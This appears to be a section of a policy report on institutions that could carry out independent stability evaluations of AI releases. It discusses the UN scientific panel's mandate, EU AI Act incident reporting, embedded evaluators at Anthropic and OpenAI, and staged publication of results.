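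### The UN panel and its military exclusion

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) looks like a natural candidate for the international role. The UN General Assembly established it in 2025. Its 40 members include two from the United States, two from China and one from Russia, and they serve in a personal capacity. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026.

But the resolution that created the panel limits it to the "non-military domain". The report therefore leaves out military uses of AI, autonomous weapons, and even chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. The panel could study how quickly A's hospitals repair their software and perhaps why allies protest, but not whether B's army had put missiles on alert. Cyber security would be hard to classify, because armed forces run some of the agencies that attack and defend networks.

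The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on insufficient evidence or wait and risk acting too late. It also argues that evaluators should examine the deployed system, including its tools, users and surroundings, rather than the model alone. Both points fit the protocol, but the panel's seven subject areas don't include relations between states, and it found only limited evidence on whether existing AI rules work.

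The mandate leaves the panel some room for further work. The panel plans short briefs on pressing issues, including how to evaluate the rules, and says it is ready to take on tasks from member states. Its next annual report will inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Military AI is discussed separately. SIPRI reports that the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on it in 2026, but describes many discussions of AI, peace and security as still exploratory.

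### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) explains that the term covers significant effects from a model's reach, or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they must always assess four risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

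International stability is not on that list. A developer could include it as a threat to public security or to society as a whole, but the code contains no instruction to measure whether a release alarms a rival government. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The code does require developers to monitor models after release, including by giving independent evaluators access, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The first report is due within two days if a model is involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. By comparison, OpenAI took at least 29 days to email the Australian government after recording the Medicare breach.

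These reports could be very useful to an evaluator studying the cyber route, but they would be much less useful for the other two routes in the protocol. If B funded a rival model or an ally cancelled talks with A, neither event would count as a serious incident.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with employee-like access, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the accord did not specify how the reviews should work.

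Anthropic first chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

METR has no such business relationship and takes no payment for its assessments, though developers give it free access to models. In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team would get employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly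 whether it thinks they were justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need its approval to publish.

The first result came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see the gaps. They still have to trust METR's judgement on the central points.

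OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

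NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports a complaint that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

Formally independent evaluators can also feel pressure to be polite. When METR and Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. Reuters reports that this concern affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Developers' employees may feel pressure as well. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, and that two of them believe it was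 because of how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

None of the announced assessments covers international stability. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* concentrates on misaligned behaviour, control of AI agents and the speed of AI research. The speed of research is the most closely related to stability, because evidence that one company is speeding up could lead its rivals to hurry. Embedded evaluators could still carry out part of the protocol, such as checking the access log and confirming that the developer applied the thresholds, but they would need other partners to find out what B's government thought.

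### Could publishing the results do harm?

Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That concern is reasonable, and the imagined evaluation would raise others. A list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. B might start a crash programme if it learned that A's firms had become much harder to hack. During a crisis between the two countries, even an accurate report could make an attack seem more urgent.

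Secrecy has its own risks. B may assume that the model is more dangerous than it is, and A's allies can't judge whether the developer is right to exclude them. Secrecy also protects a developer from criticism. The evaluator can reduce these problems by giving different people different amounts of detail.

| Recipient | Timing | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of affected software | At once | Technical details of the flaws |
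| Reviewers with security clearance, from several countries | At each review | The full evidence, including redacted passages |
| The public | On a date fixed before the release | Conclusions, ranges, methods and a description of what is missing |
| The public, later | After 18 months | Remaining evidence that is no longer dangerous |

Delays in publication also need fixed rules. Suppose half of all evaluations are unfavourable, and a developer delays 60% of those but only 20% of the favourable ones. Three quarters of the delayed reports will then be unfavourable, and a government that knows this will treat every delay as a sign of an unfavourable result. Fixed publication dates avoid this problem. In a crisis, someone independent of the developer and both governments could postpone publication by up to 30 days, for reasons written into the plan beforehand.

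The exact thresholds should stay sealed until after the review, because B could otherwise stage a few intrusions to trigger a pause. If the international body holds them, everyone can later verify that the developer didn't change them.

A and B should also receive the public findings at the same time. If A's government got them a week early, B could suspect that A had changed them, and the evaluator would have added to the distrust between the two countries.
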